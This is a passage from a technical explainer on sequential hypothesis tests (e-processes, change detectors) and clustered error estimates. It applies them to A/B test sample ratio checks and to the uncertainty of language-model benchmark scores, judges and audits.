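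Companies that run online experiments use tests of this kind to detect sample ratio mismatch, a deviation from the intended proportions of users assigned to each version of a website. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that replaced eBay's early checks, which produced many false alerts. The new method runs two of Wald's tests at once, one for a surplus and one for a shortfall, and each looks for a deviation of up to 1 percentage point. On data from 519 experiments, with an average of 29 daily checks each, repeated chi-square tests at the 1 percent level gave 719 false alerts and the new method gave 16. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 28 to 95 percent.

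Part of this improvement is unrelated to sequential testing, because eBay's method deliberately ignores tiny deviations, while the chi-square method tests for deviations of any size. Nie and colleagues also counted an alert as correct if the two groups differed in size by more than 1 percent, a rule that can be wrong for small samples. Both methods caught about 48 percent of the cases that this rule marked as faulty.

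### Why an alarm at 20 is safe at any time

eBay's method has no lower boundary. It never declares an experiment sound and keeps monitoring until the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or the experiment ends. It might seem that a fair draw would eventually reach 20 by luck, as it eventually fails a repeated chi-square test, but at least 95 percent of fair draws never do.

To see why, we can treat a measure of evidence like the likelihood ratio as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null distribution, as *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) does. The gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each draw. In the example above, their money is multiplied by 1.32 if the suspect subject comes up and by 0.893 if it doesn't. If the draws are fair, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.32 + 0.75 × 0.893, which is 1, so on average the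 gambler neither gains nor loses. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

Suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching $20. A gambler who can't go into debt can't make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to stop, so the average wealth at the end is at most $1. If more than 1 gambler in 20 reached $20, those gamblers alone would bring the average above $1. The probability of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5 percent. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*, which is called Ville's inequality.

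An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the null distribution holds, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 under the null distribution is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every draw, stop early, or carry on after a disappointing result. If the process reaches 20 and later falls, the alarm still counts.

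One drawback of this freedom is that 20 is a stricter threshold than most testers need. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that they can use a lower one if they commit to a maximum number of draws. They can still stop early, but they may lose control of the false-alarm rate if they continue past the maximum. One way to find the lower threshold is to simulate 10,000 fair runs of the maximum length, record the highest value the e-process reaches in each, and take the value that only 5 percent of the runs exceed.

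Researchers have also begun to use e-processes to decide how many questions a language model needs to answer. *CELEUS* (2026) updates a confidence interval for the model's score after each question and stops when the interval is narrow enough. It used 54 to 62 percent fewer questions than the methods its developers compared it with. It is more likely to select questions predicted to be most informative, so a chi-square test against the benchmark's subject shares could reject a draw that worked as designed. An e-process remains valid if the log contains the selection probabilities for each draw, because the tester can divide by the probability that applied to that draw, which keeps the bet fair even as the probabilities change. Choosing questions uniformly at random may do just as well. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that it sometimes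 beat more elaborate rules.

### When the form of the bias is unknown

A tester often has no particular bias in mind. In the running example, any of the four pools could be too large or too small. For this case, Lindon and Malek use an e-process that estimates the bias from the draws as they arrive. They designed it for online experiments, and a related test of theirs took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60 percent of a streaming service's devices.

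Before each draw, the tester uses the counts so far to predict the probability that each pool will come up next. To avoid extreme predictions at the start, they add a fixed number *a* to every count. With four pools, the predicted probability of a pool that has supplied *S* of the first *n* questions is (*a* + *S*)/(4*a* + *n*). After the draw, the tester multiplies the e-process by the predicted probability of the pool that came up, divided by its null probability of 0.25.

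Suppose *a* is 1. Before the first draw, every pool has a predicted probability of 1/4, so the e-process stays at 1 whichever pool is drawn. If the first question comes from biology, the predicted probabilities for the second draw are 2/5 for biology and 1/5 for each of the other subjects. Another biology question multiplies the e-process by 1.6, and any other subject multiplies it by 0.8. If the draws are fair, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.

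The average is always 1 because the null probabilities cancel. Each pool contributes its null probability times the ratio of its predicted probability to its null probability. This product equals the predicted probability, and the predicted probabilities add up to 1. The process is a martingale however bad the predictions are, as long as the tester makes them before seeing the draw. Bad predictions reduce the test's power but don't cause extra false alarms.

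Multiplying all the steps together gives a formula for the value after *n* draws with counts *S*₁ to *S*₄:

*E* = 4ⁿ × [Γ(4*a*) / Γ(4*a* + *n*)] × the product over the four pools of [Γ(*a* + *S*ᵢ) / Γ(*a*)]

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(*m*) = (*m* − 1)! for any positive whole number *m*. If the null probabilities are unequal, the factor 4ⁿ becomes 1 divided by the null probability of the whole sequence. Most statistical software can compute the logarithm of Γ, which avoids enormous numbers.

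The formula contains only the counts, so the order of the draws doesn't affect the final value. Earlier values can still depend on it, so two samples with the same final counts can differ in whether they reached 20 along the way.

*E* is a Bayes factor that compares the null distribution with an alternative in which the true shares are random and follow a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares. The number *a* sets the tester's prior, meaning their assumptions about the shares before any draws. With *a* = 1, the prior is flat, so every possible division among the pools is equally plausible. A larger *a* concentrates the prior around equal shares.

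If the draws are biased, the process eventually passes any threshold. Lindon and Malek show that in the long run its logarithm grows by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* with each draw. This divergence is Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*p₀*), where *p* is each pool's true probability and *p₀* its null probability. For shares of 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent, it is 0.0171. For small biases, it is about half of Σ(*p* − *p₀*)²/*p₀*, the quantity that determines the power of the chi-square test, so as with that test, halving the bias means about four times as many draws are needed.

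### Choosing the prior in advance

If a gambler had known the final shares of the running example from the start and bet accordingly, the logarithm of their wealth would have grown by 0.0171 per draw, or 6.83 over 400 draws, turning $1 into about $930. The e-process has to estimate the shares from the draws, which reduces its growth by an amount that depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior count per pool (*a*) | Typical distance of a pool's share from 25% under this prior | Value after 132, 96, 88 and 84 |
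|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 19 percentage points | 0.66 |
| 25 | 4.3 points | 22 |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 12 |

With a flat prior, the process ends below 1, so the final counts slightly favor fair draws over the flat alternative, even though a single chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.0024. With a prior count of 25 for each pool, the process ends above 20, and the tester can reject the hypothesis of fair draws at the 5 percent level.

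The flat prior performs poorly because it spreads its weight over very large biases, such as one pool supplying 80 percent of the questions. After a single biology question, it raises the predicted probability of biology from 25 percent to 40 percent, while the prior of 25 raises it only to 25.7 percent. Most of the early bets under the flat prior are therefore too large, and later gains must make up for the losses. The real deviations are between 1 and 8 percentage points, about the size that the prior of 25 assumes. Under the prior of 100, the bets on the surplus in the first pool are always too small.

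If the shares stayed exactly at 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent, the process would reach 20 after about 390 draws with the prior of 25 and about 640 with the flat prior. Both would eventually grow at the same rate. A flat prior is reasonable for catching a shuffling bug that puts nearly every correct answer under A, because any version of the test would detect that quickly. For catching a bias of a few percentage points, a prior that puts more weight on biases of that size is a better choice.

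The tester must choose the prior before seeing the draws. A tester who tries several priors and reports the highest value no longer has an e-process. The extreme case is to use the final shares as if they had been known from the start. With four pools and fair draws, the value calculated this way exceeds 20 about 11 percent of the time at a single look, and more often with repeated looks.

A tester who can't decide between priors can run several and average them, since the average of several fair games is also a fair game. In the running example, splitting the money equally between the flat prior and the prior of 25 would have ended at about 11.6, not quite enough to reject. The average of two processes is always at least half the better one, and at this level of bias about 40 more draws can make up a factor of 2.

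### Bias that starts late

A pipeline may work properly for months and then break after a software update. An e-process that has been running since the beginning is slow to react because its value has fallen with each bet on a bias that wasn't there. After 10,000 perfectly even draws, the process with the flat prior stands at about 0.000006. To raise an alarm, it must reach 20, an increase by a factor of more than 3 million.

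The old draws also distort the predictions. If the shares suddenly change to 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent, the predictions still depend mostly on the 10,000 earlier, evenly split draws and adjust only gradually. It takes about 3,400 further draws to reach 20, compared with 640 if the tester had restarted when the shares changed.

A likelihood ratio for a single named bias does even worse, because it always tests for the same bias and its logarithm falls at a constant rate while the draws are even. In the 33 percent example, the logarithm falls by 0.0152 per draw and reaches −152 after 10,000 even draws. Recovering takes about 9,700 biased draws. Wald's original test avoids this by stopping at the lower boundary, but it then misses any fault that begins later. Methods like eBay's, which calculate the ratio from cumulative counts and never stop for a pass, have this problem if an experiment runs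 for a long time before something breaks.

### Restarting the test

The solution is to keep starting new tests, so that one of them always begins close to the change. Factories have monitored production lines in this way since the 1950s. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe the two classic versions, both of which need only one stored number. After each draw, the tester updates that number using the same multiplier as in Wald's test, here 1.32 or 0.893:

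- CUSUM: new value = multiplier × the larger of the old value and 1
- Shiryaev–Roberts: new value = multiplier × (old value + 1)

CUSUM gives the largest likelihood ratio among tests started at each draw so far. If the current ratio falls below 1, a new test starting at 1 has a higher value, so the calculation continues from there. A long run of fair draws therefore can't reduce it to e⁻¹⁵². Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios of all the tests instead of taking the largest.

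An alarm at 20 would no longer be safe. In the betting game, a new gambler now arrives with $1 before every draw, so after *n* fair draws the gamblers have *n* dollars in total on average. Given enough time, their total can exceed any threshold by luck. Shin and colleagues call a process an *e-detector* if, under the null distribution, its average value whenever the tester stops is at most the average number of draws by then. The sum of the restarted tests has this property, and so does CUSUM, which uses the largest of those tests, because the largest can't exceed the sum.

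Suppose the tester raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches 200,000. At the moment of a false alarm, the gamblers have at least $200,000, and on average they can't have more dollars than they brought in. The average number of fair draws before a false alarm, called the *average run length*, is therefore at least 200,000. This replaces the old guarantee of a 95 percent chance of no false alarm ever. A restarted test that runs forever may be certain to give a false alarm eventually, but such alarms are rare.

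The average run length alone could hide a high risk of early false alarms. A useless rule that raises an alarm at the first draw half the time, and otherwise waits for 400,000 draws, also has an average run length of about 200,000. E-detectors rule this out. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* draws is at most *t* divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 200,000, the probability is at most 5 percent over the first 10,000 draws, the same limit that an ordinary e-process maintains over any number of draws.

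The detection delay no longer depends on how long the pipeline worked properly. The sum of all the tests is at least as large as the test that started at the change, so the alarm comes no later than it would from that test alone with the same threshold, as *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out. For the 33 percent bias, a test that starts at the change takes about 760 draws to reach the threshold of 200,000. That threshold is 10,000 times higher than before, but it adds fewer than 600 draws to the delay because the test grows exponentially once the bias begins.

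A tester can keep the original guarantee by giving each new gambler less money than the last. If the gambler who arrives before draw *k* gets 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) dollars, the gamblers' starting money never adds up to more than $1. The money they currently hold, plus the money set aside for gamblers still to come, is an ordinary e-process, so the tester can raise an alarm when it reaches $20. The gambler who arrives just after 10,000 draws starts with a hundred-millionth of a dollar and needs about 1,300 biased draws to turn that into $20.

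| Test | Alarm at | Limit on false alarms | Draws needed after a change at draw 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for 33%, never restarted | 20 | 5% over all time | 9,700 |
| Multinomial e-process, flat prior, never restarted | 20 | 5% over all time | 3,400 |
| Likelihood ratio restarted at every draw, with shrinking stakes | 20 | 5% over all time | At most about 1,300 |
| Likelihood ratio restarted at every draw, with equal stakes | 200,000 | 5% in the first 10,000 draws; average run length at least 200,000 | At most about 760 |

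These figures assume that the counts follow the stated shares exactly, so individual runs will vary. They also assume that the tester named the right subject. The multinomial e-process can be restarted too, but it has no one-line update because each restarted copy has its own counts. It takes less computation to run a Shiryaev–Roberts calculation for each of the four subjects and average the results. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is still an e-detector. At worst, averaging divides the successful e-detector's value by 4, which delays the alarm by about 90 draws.

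The threshold should depend on how many draws the pipeline makes and how many false alarms the evaluators have time to investigate. With a threshold of 200,000, a pipeline that makes 1,000 draws a day will run for at least 200 days on average before a false alarm. Across 50 such pipelines, there could be one every four days. Raising the threshold to 10 million would extend that interval to 200 days, but it would also delay detecting the 33 percent bias by about 240 draws, or a quarter of a day.

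## When trials are not independent or identically distributed

The tests in the last two sections assume that trials are i.i.d. The pipeline's design determines whether draws should be i.i.d. Dependence between draws is a fault if the design makes them independent, but if the design links them, the test has to allow for the link. Outcomes are harder to handle because some questions are more difficult than others, a model often gets related questions right or wrong together, and models and graders can change during an evaluation.

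### Draws that depend on earlier draws

A program that takes a question from each pool in turn passes a test for uneven counts. So does a die that repeatedly lands on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in that order. After 600 rolls, the die's chi-square statistic is 0.

The tester can catch this by splitting the rolls into 300 consecutive pairs and counting how often each of the 36 possible pairs occurs. A fair die should produce each pair about 8.3 times. This die produces 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 a hundred times each and never produces the other 33, which gives a chi-square statistic of 3,300 with 35 degrees of freedom. With a fair die, the statistic exceeds 50 only about 5 percent of the time.

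A chi-square test on pairs of consecutive rolls needs pairs that don't overlap. If the second roll is counted in one pair with the first and in another with the third, the chi-square curve would give the wrong p-value. Another option is to count repeats. A fair die repeats its previous roll one time in six, whether or not that previous roll was itself a repeat. Eighteen rolls give 17 opportunities for a repeat, and a fair die has a 4.5 percent chance of showing none, so a tester who had decided beforehand to look for too few repeats could reject a die that showed none in 18 rolls.

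Tests on neighbouring draws can miss dependence between draws that are further apart. Suppose four workers (copies of a program running in parallel) start from the same seed and draw 100 questions each. All four draw the same questions in the same order. If the log lists every worker's first draw, then every worker's second draw, and so on, at least three in four neighbouring pairs match. If it lists each worker's draws in one block, neighbouring draws look independent and the matches are 100 places apart. The tester can compare the workers directly if the log records the worker and seed for each draw.

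Some designs create dependence on purpose. A program might shuffle the letters A to D for every group of four questions, so that each letter is correct exactly once per group. The correct letter can then repeat only between the last question of one group and the first of the next, so the overall repeat rate is one in 16 instead of one in four. A tester who expects one in four would wrongly report a fault. Simulating the program as designed gives the right baseline for any feature of the order the tester wants to check.

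### The unit of draw

The p-value of 0.0024 in the running example assumes that the program made 400 independent draws. Under some other designs, counts of 132, 96, 88 and 84 would not be unusual.

| What the program drew | Draws | Chi-square statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions from a very large benchmark | 400 | 14.4 | 0.0024 |
| 100 passages, each with four questions on one subject | 100 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
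| The same 100 questions in each of four workers | 100 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 400 questions without replacement from 1,000 | 400 | 24.0 | 0.00003 |
| 100 passages without replacement from 250 | 100 | 6.0 | 0.11 |

Reading tests often attach several questions to one passage. If the program drew passages of four questions, it made only 100 choices, and the pools got 33, 24, 22 and 21 passages where the evaluators expected 25 each. The statistic for passages is 3.6, and counting each passage's four questions as separate draws multiplies it by four, to 14.4. Fair draws of passages give 3.6 or more 31 percent of the time. Four workers with a shared seed have the same effect because they repeat each other's draws. A tester who overlooks either problem and applies the usual 5 percent threshold will reject about 58 percent of fair samples.

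All four counts are multiples of four, which would happen in only about one in 64 samples if the draws were independent. This is weak evidence when noticed only after seeing the counts, but it is a good reason to look for repeated question IDs.

Sampling without replacement has the opposite effect, because each question taken from a pool leaves fewer there to take, which pulls the counts back towards their expected values. When a program draws *n* questions from *N*, the variance of each count shrinks by a factor of (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). For 400 out of 1,000 the factor is 0.60, so the standard deviation of a pool's count falls from 8.7 to 6.7. This makes the surplus of 32 in the first pool more surprising, and dividing the statistic by 0.60 raises it to 24.0. A tester who skips this correction will reject only about 0.5 percent of sound samples instead of 5 percent, and will miss biases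 that the corrected test could detect. If the benchmark had 10,000 questions, the corrected statistic would be 15.0, and the correction would hardly matter.

The tester should count the unit that the program drew. If it drew passages, the tester counts passages, and each pool's expected share is its share of the passages rather than of the questions. This also works when some passages have three questions and others have ten. The log needs an ID for each passage, since question IDs alone may not show which questions were drawn together.

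Evaluators sometimes share a seed on purpose, because when they compare two models they usually want both to answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the two scores on each question, because both models tend to score low on the same questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the comparison by a third. If two models answer the same 400 questions, the 800 answers in the log come from only 400 draws.

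### Questions of different difficulty

A model may pass one question 95 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, so its outcomes on a fixed list of questions are not identically distributed. Putting the questions in random order makes a stable model's outcomes *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of a given set of results is equally probable. Exchangeable outcomes are identically distributed but need not be independent. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled pack changes the probabilities for the next.

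A permutation test requires only that the trials be exchangeable. Suppose a tester suspects that a model got worse halfway through a run. They calculate the difference in pass rate between the first and second halves, shuffle the recorded results 9,999 times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The test works for any mixture of difficulties and for questions drawn without replacement. It fails if the questions are ordered from easy to hard. It also fails if questions about the same passage are grouped together, unless the tester shuffles whole passages.

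The error bar on a score depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the question scores, treats the questions as a random sample from that population. It is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because a fixed set of questions adds no error from sampling questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

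If the probability of a pass is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across the questions, as Miller supposes, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance and the model's inconsistency on each question for the other two thirds. Asking every question many times removes only the variance from inconsistency.

### What clustered answers are worth

Related questions cause more trouble because a model that misreads a passage may fail every question about it, and the tester learns less from those failures than from failures on unrelated questions. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters of related questions rather than within them. When ρ is 0, scores within a cluster are no more alike than any others, and when it is 1, a model gets the same result on every question in a cluster.

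With *m* questions per cluster, each answer has *m* − 1 partners whose errors are correlated with its own. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

This is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. If clusters differ in size, their average size usually gives a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

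If 400 answers come in clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same cluster, the design effect is 2.9. The answers then give as much information as 400/2.9, or about 138, independent ones. If the score is 75 percent, its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, rather than the 2.2 it would be if all 400 answers were independent.

Adding more questions about the same passages would help little. Doubling the number of questions per passage to 40 gives 800 answers, but these are equivalent to only 163 independent answers, and no number of extra questions can raise that figure above 200. Doubling the number of passages instead raises it to 276.

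The formula also covers repeated runs if each question is treated as a cluster of answers. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to coding tasks that a system attempts several times. With Miller's evenly spread difficulties, ρ is 1/3, so answering 100 questions four times each gives 400 answers that count as 200 independent ones.

Correlations in real benchmarks range from almost 0 to almost 1. Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each maths question in ten languages. Squaring these factors gives the design effects, and the formula then gives approximate values of ρ.

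*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates ρ for two more benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic makes many maths problems from one template by changing details such as the numbers, and SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports ρ for a test of industrial maintenance advice, with about 45 questions generated from each rule.

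| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | ρ | What 400 answers in clusters of ten would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repository | 0.04 | 294 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 0.09 | 221 |
| MGSM | Question, in ten languages | 0.28 | 114 |
| DROP | Passage | 0.54 | 68 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Template | 0.74 | 52 |
| DiagnosticIQ | Rule | 0.90 | 44 |

These values depend on the model as well as the benchmark. Qiu's figure for GSM-Symbolic comes from one small maths model. For SWE-bench, Qiu used 129 public submissions, and ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90 percent of them.

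The correction changes the conclusions at the bottom of the table. DiagnosticIQ has just over 5,000 questions, but they give only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The 95 percent interval around a score of 75 percent widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and the benchmark's developers conclude that it can't separate three leading models whose scores are within a point of each other. That may be too pessimistic, because all the models answered the same questions. They should therefore be compared by the differences between them on each rule, which may vary much less than the scores.

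The effect of clustering also depends on how tasks are drawn. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks one at a time from all 500, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the full-benchmark score 95 percent of the time, even though the tasks come from only 12 repositories. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave only as much precision as about 26 drawn one at a time. With either method, an evaluator who wants to generalise to new repositories has to treat the 12 repositories as a sample.

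A high ρ doesn't prove that questions share a source. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. Drawing whole groups made scores much more variable, as the formula predicts. When Qiu kept the same mix of subjects and difficulties in every draw, the ordinary intervals were wide enough again.

### Calculating clustered errors

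Miller's advice for evaluations with related questions is to report clustered standard errors, together with the number of clusters. The calculation starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for related questions:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to score above its average on both questions in a pair, or below it on both, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. The products roughly cancel if scores on related questions are no more alike than scores on other questions. The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ or have clusters of equal size, but should first average repeated answers to one question into a single score, because counting them as separate trials breaks the independence assumption.

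Recent work applies the idea beyond reading passages. *LUCID* (2026) clusters the steps of a model's reasoning by problem, since steps from one problem share errors. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark built from research papers and code repositories, uses a clustered bootstrap. It picks source clusters at random with replacement, keeps all the items in each, and recalculates the scores, repeating this 10,000 times to measure how much the scores vary.

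All these methods use the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters differ, so they need many clusters. Qiu tested this by drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from fewer and fewer templates. A 95 percent interval should contain the true score 95 percent of the time.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Ordinary interval contains true score | Clustered bootstrap interval contains true score |
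|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The clustered bootstrap succeeded 53 percent of the time with two SWE-bench repositories. It never succeeded with one, because every resample then contains the same tasks and the interval has no width.

Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. When the GSM-Symbolic problems came from few templates, estimating ρ from 15 original questions and their variants restored coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, to between 93 and 98 percent on the other questions. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16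 attempts succeeds, coverage with ten templates was only 76 percent.

Sampling without replacement also affects the standard deviation. The simple formula for independent samples predicts that samples of ten templates should have 2.77 times the standard deviation of samples of a hundred, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The hundred-template samples used much of the available pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at the hardest level, so they varied less than independent samples would. Qiu's prediction was 3.49 after accounting for this.

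Some dependence affects every answer in a run. If one judge with one prompt grades everything, a harsh judge lowers all the scores together, and data from that run alone cannot show how much the scores would change with another judge. Intervals calculated only from repeated runs leave out this variation between judges, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

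### Tests that need only the next probability

The betting argument behind e-processes requires only that the gambler's average multiplier on the next draw be 1, given everything that has happened so far. The draws can therefore depend on each other and their probabilities can change, provided that the tester uses the correct probability for each draw given the past. This property is called *conditional validity*.

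Sampling without replacement is a simple example of dependent trials. Suppose a benchmark has 250 questions in each of four pools, and the first 200 draws include 42 from the first pool. That pool now holds 208 of the remaining 800 questions, so the next draw comes from it with probability 0.26. A gambler who still uses 0.25 with the multipliers from Wald's test, 1.32 and 0.893, will gain about 0.4 percent on average on the next draw even if the program is sound. Recalculating the multipliers as 0.33/0.26 and 0.67/0.74 brings their average back to exactly 1. The tester only has to keep track of how many questions are left in each pool.

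A tester can also bet on dependence between draws. For the four workers with a shared seed, the tester could bet that the next question has an even chance of coming from the same pool as the last one. The tester's money doubles when the pool repeats and falls by a third when it doesn't. If the workers' draws are listed in turn, the pool repeats about 81 percent of the time, and the e-process reaches 20 by the sixth bet.

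Outcomes are harder to test because the null hypothesis rarely fixes the probability of each one. Suppose two models have the same average score on a 100-question benchmark, but the first is 20 points better on the first 50 questions and the second is 20 points better on the rest. A gambler who bets on the questions in order will see the first model winning, raise the stakes, and perhaps reach a wealth of 20, triggering the alarm, before the second model starts to win. This would be a false alarm if the test is meant to determine which model is better overall.

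In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this by updating the evidence only after a complete run of the benchmark. They divide the questions into blocks beforehand and bet hypothetical money on each block in proportion to its size, so gains on some blocks cancel losses on others when the models are equal overall. Answers within a block, such as the turns of one conversation, can depend on each other in any way.

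To check for false results, one study split 20 runs of the same model into two groups of ten and compared the groups as if they were different models. Using a method that assumes i.i.d. questions led to one group being rated better more often than using the study's own method. Variation between runs was also large enough to change rankings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ranking of ten models from a single run differed from the 20-run ranking in 9 of 20 cases.

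With smaller blocks, the method needs fewer runs but must assume more independence. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, it identified the top four models after four runs. When Gao and colleagues treated each complete run as one block, which allows any dependence between questions, it could not identify them in 20 runs. Even that version assumes that complete runs are i.i.d. Different seeds don't guarantee this if the runs share a cache, the state of a provider's servers or a source of randomness in the grader. Evaluators can't verify it from the table of scores, so they have to know how the runs were made.

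### A time trend that affects both models

Suppose a developer randomly assigns incoming tasks to two versions of a model, half to each, and the tasks get harder over the week. On Monday the new version passes 60 percent of its tasks and the old version passes 50 percent. By Friday the rates are 24 and 20 percent. Neither version has a constant pass rate, so a test that assumes a constant rate can give wrong results.

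Lindon and Malek remove the trend by ignoring failures and considering only which version produces the next pass. The probability that it is the new version is 60/(60 + 50), or 6/11, on Monday and 24/(24 + 20), also 6/11, on Friday, because the common change in difficulty cancels. If the versions are equally good, the probability is always 1/2, so the tester can feed the sequence of passes into the multinomial e-process from the last section. In general, the null probabilities are the shares of tasks assigned to each version.

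The idea resembles an experiment Wald described, in which two guns fire at a target at the same time so that gusts of wind affect both equally. Lindon and Malek used it to compare two versions of a streaming company's signup page. When they assumed that each page's signup rate was constant, their confidence intervals at different times eventually contradicted each other, which showed that the rates were changing. When they assumed only that the ratio between the rates was constant, the contradiction disappeared, and they could have declared a winner after about one week instead of nine.

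A test of whether two versions are equally good remains valid under any trend that affects both in the same way. To estimate how much better one version is, the tester also needs the ratio of their pass rates to stay constant, which is less plausible for models with high scores. For example, if the old version passes 50 percent of tasks and the new one 60 percent, and easier tasks then raise the old version to 90 percent, the new one would have to reach 108 percent. The method also treats successive passes as independent once the trend has cancelled. If the developer assigns related tasks in batches, the unit of draw is again the batch.

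### Audits that choose cases as they go

Auditors with a small budget often look for weaknesses by following up on earlier failures. The cases they choose are neither independent nor representative, so the model's average score on them is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy, though it can still support a narrower claim.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the hypothesis that the model meets a minimum pass rate on every group that makes up at least a set share of all cases, such as 5 percent. The auditor picks any group they suspect, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the model will do worse than the minimum. They can switch groups after every result.

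If the minimum pass rate is 80 percent and the auditor bets on a rate of 60 percent, each failure multiplies the e-process by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The average multiplier is 1 at a true pass rate of 80 percent and less than 1 at any higher rate. So if every group meets the minimum, no strategy for choosing groups can make the e-process grow on average. If the auditor finds a group with a 50 percent pass rate, the e-process reaches 20 after about 15 cases from that group. At 60 percent, it takes about 29.

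Zhou and colleagues used GPQA questions to simulate models that were weak in chemistry, and an auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. They also audited a system that extracts information on housing, substance use and other social conditions from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88 percent overall but ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The automated auditor learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on the weak categories, without being told what the categories were.

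The guarantee holds however the auditor chooses a group, but only if the auditor then draws a case from it at random. An auditor who picks the hardest case by hand can appear to prove a weakness that doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues also assume that scores are i.i.d. given the query, which related cases or a changing model would violate.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. To declare a pass, the auditor must use up a search budget set in advance and then show that the groups they are now choosing meet the minimum. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a weakness, because they never concentrated on it. A pass shows that the model is sound everywhere only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists.

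### When the judge changes

Developers who monitor a product often use a language model as the judge. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse or the provider may have updated the judge, and developers can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses 200 old answers with human ratings as anchors. After every fifth item of normal traffic, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor, and an e-process tracks the gap between its score and the human rating. A change in the product can't affect this gap, because the anchors never change. Li attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a set number of items after it, and to the product otherwise.

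Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers, in 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items where the judging changed after item 300. In one experiment, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and gave slightly higher scores. In another, the judge got a stricter prompt.

| Test applied to the anchor scores | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected new model | Detected stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
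| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every score | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test's false alarms are another example of the errors caused by repeated looks at the data, which Pocock studied. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms, but it detected the new model no more often than it raised them.

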